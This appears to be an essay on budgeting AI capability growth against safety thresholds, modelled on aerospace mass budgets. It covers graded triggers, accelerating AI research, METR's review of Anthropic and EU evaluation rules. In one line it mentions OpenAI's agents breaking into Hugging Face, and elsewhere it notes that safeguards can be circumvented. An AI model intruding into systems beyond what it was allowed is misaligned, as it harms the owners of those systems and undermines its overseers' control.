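A test can also miss an ability completely. Early mass estimates leave out parts too, but weighing the finished vehicle includes their mass. No equivalent final measurement exists for an AI model, so its margin shouldn't shrink to zero.

The test and the limit also have to use the same kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. A developer that judged its safeguards against real work but measured its models on benchmarks would therefore act too early. Judging safeguards against benchmarks and measuring models on real work would be worse, because the developer would act too late.

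### When growth is the product

People buy a new AI model because it can do more than the last one, whereas added mass is no reason to buy a satellite. An AI developer therefore has little reason to limit capability growth for its own sake, as a mass control board limits mass growth.

This difference is smaller than it looks. Aircraft owners want new radars and weapons, but the F-35's extra equipment still needed more cooling than the aircraft had. A capability budget likewise doesn't have to discourage growth. The developer uses it to compare growth with the safeguards and see when they need strengthening.

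The remedies differ because engineers can remove weight from an overweight spacecraft, but a developer is unlikely to make its new model worse. The developer will usually have to raise the limit with better safeguards, restrict who can use the model or delay it. If measured ability is 1 hour and doubles every four months, it reaches a fixed 8-hour limit in a year. If better safeguards also double the limit every eight months, ability takes two years to reach it. The developer then needs to forecast its safeguards as well as its models.

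Developers have more data on models than on safeguards. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026, and that it rose faster after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That figure measures effort but doesn't show how much more capable a model the resulting safeguards can handle.

### A limit that people have to judge

A safeguard's limit is partly a matter of opinion, unlike a launcher's capacity, which engineers work out from physics and testing. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) write in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the thresholds in company policies differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. They propose a method for setting common thresholds that starts from a model's expected harm for hacking and biological misuse, and from the observed rate of AI progress for automated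 AI research.

The limit can also rise or fall. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects thresholds and safeguards to change together as society adapts to more capable AI. For example, a model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous once companies have used similar models to fix those flaws. Launchers seldom lose half their capacity overnight, but an AI limit could halve that quickly if someone found a way around a safeguard. A drop from 8 to 4 hours would use up the whole one-doubling margin in the earlier table, even though the model hadn't changed.

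Vehicle limits are also partly a matter of choice. NASA was able to raise the lunar module's weight limit because it had set the limit itself, and the Pentagon lengthened the F-35B's permitted take-off run. These cases suggest that a developer shouldn't be able to raise its limit as soon as a model approaches it. The developer could set the limit before seeing the test result and raise it only after outsiders have failed to break the improved safeguards. The limit could still be wrong, but the developer couldn't choose it to suit the model.

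Anterola and colleagues also warn that without common minimum thresholds, companies may compete by lowering their standards. A budget can't prevent this, because a developer can stay within a budget by setting the limit high enough.

### Growth rates that change

Past rates may not hold, and they may fail more systematically than in spacecraft engineering, because a better AI model can help its developer build a better successor.

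Some well-informed people had expected much less than the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Suppose a developer budgets for time horizons that double every four months, and progress then becomes 1.9 times as fast. If the speed-up applies equally to time horizons, they will double about every two months and grow about sevenfold between tests. The six-month trigger would have to fall from 2.8 hours to 1.1 hours. It would have to fall to 1.7 hours if progress became 1.5 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, and to about 26 minutes if it became 2.8 times as fast, the high end.

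Alternatively, the developer could keep the trigger and test about every three months instead of every six. The test interval is easier to adjust than a mass limit, because a project can't move the launch closer whenever its growth forecast looks doubtful. Changing the interval works only if the developer notices the acceleration, so the developer should recalculate the rate after every round of tests and include unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress.

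Spacecraft engineers have decades of records, yet the American standard still sets the starting allowance and margin too low, so even good records help little unless people use them to change the budget.

### After release

Uncertainty about a model falls as training goes on, because the developer can test each checkpoint and less training remains, so the allowance can shrink much as it does for a spacecraft. The uncertainty grows again at release, because users may connect the model to new tools or give it far more computing time than the testers did.

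The growth allowance for an aircraft in service is a closer precedent for budgeting AI capability than a spacecraft's mass budget. Like an aircraft, a model needs two allowances, one that shrinks during training and another that begins at release.

Suppose a finished model is measured at 5 hours and the limit is 8. Adding the half doubling for weak elicitation gives a predicted ability of 7.1 hours, so the developer might release it with a small margin. The same result is well above the 2.8-hour trigger for the model line, so the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards before training a successor, even though the present model was acceptable.

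An allowance of half a doubling may be too small for a released model. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games, although that score isn't a time horizon. Under the EU code, developers should keep monitoring models on the market, much as aircraft are reweighed in service, and use what they learn to forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier.

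A model that anyone can download needs the largest allowance. Its developer can't withdraw it or limit its tools, so the allowance has to cover years of other people's improvements instead of the six months until the next test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also says a margin of safety is especially necessary for such models.

### Who reports the number

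Just as bidders for spacecraft contracts gain from low mass estimates, AI developers gain from low estimates of dangerous ability, because a model below the trigger can go on sale sooner. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and said it did not "adequately support its conclusion". Anthropic based part of its case on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

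Self-reports can mislead in the other direction too. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model later said they were about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports, while METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled. Even a developer that wants an honest budget therefore needs a better measure than its employees' impressions.

Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration is reached when its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. The podcast host Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

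The August judgement may have been correct at the time, since METR's estimate is for October and covers only well-specified tasks. But without an earlier warning level, a speed-up of 1.9 times is treated the same as one of 1.2. In September, according to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the report published with the model) put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A warning level at 1.5 would have alerted the company then, without anyone having to settle whether the speed-up had reached 2.

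Developers also have an incentive to report high scores when they advertise a model, so reviewers could require the safety tests to at least match the computing time and quality of tools used for the developer's best advertised result.

Outside review helps only if the reviewers see the important evidence and can report what they find. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access but kept the right to redact any non-public information. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. By contrast, the customer on a spacecraft's control board doesn't usually have to take the mass figures on trust.

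The EU code gives independent evaluators more freedom in some respects. Developers have to give enough of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' results by more than 30 business days. But these rules cover models on the market, and much of the evidence of Anthropic's acceleration came from models it hadn't released.

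### What transfers from aerospace

The aerospace percentages don't transfer, nor does the schedule on which margin falls to zero by launch. Four practices do.

**Stated allowances.** A developer can publish its measured result, expected growth, elicitation allowance, margin and limit as separate figures. Readers could then see whether a safe-looking total depended on an unrealistically low growth rate, and a later test could show which figure was wrong. The EU code already requires developers to describe to the AI Office their safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would fail.

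**Graded triggers.** With the earlier allowances of two doublings and a margin of one, the grades for an 8-hour limit would be:

| Grade | Measured horizon | Meaning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Under 1 hour | The full margin is left | Test again in six months |
| Yellow | 1–2 hours | Expected growth fits, but uses some of the margin | Test every three months and start on stronger safeguards |
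| Red | Over 2 hours | Expected growth would exceed the limit | Hold further training until the safeguards are ready |

Claude Opus 4 would have been graded yellow at 1.7 hours, and Opus 4.5 red at 5.3. Anthropic could have started on stronger safeguards about six months earlier than with the single 2.8-hour trigger. With a test every three months, green extends to 1.7 hours and red starts at 3.4, so a developer can regain some margin by testing more often, without changing its model. The policy should specify the response to each grade from the start, whereas the Air Force's schedule leaves responses to each project.

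The people building a model could use its expected growth allowance without asking, as engineers do with theirs, but they would need permission from someone outside the team to use the margin. A regulator or a board with outside members could hold the margin, provided it can see unreleased models and doesn't depend on the model's sales. It would need to act within days, because a month's delay is a quarter of the doubling time at the four-month rate.

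Each record in a shared growth database would need the model's test results and their ranges, along with the tasks, tools and computing limits used. It should also include later tests of the same model with better tools, which separate gains in elicitation from gains between models. Testers can't always recover this information afterwards. When METR changed its set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others needed major changes to their software.

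OpenAI supports part of this idea, saying that AI companies should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Companies will probably resist sharing detailed results, since Anthropic said it made redactions to protect information that could help other developers. Spacecraft builders also compete, but MacKenzie and Burgess could study 21 contracts because government customers had kept the records. A regulator or independent institute could similarly collect AI results in confidence and publish only the spread of growth between tests, which developers need to set their allowances.
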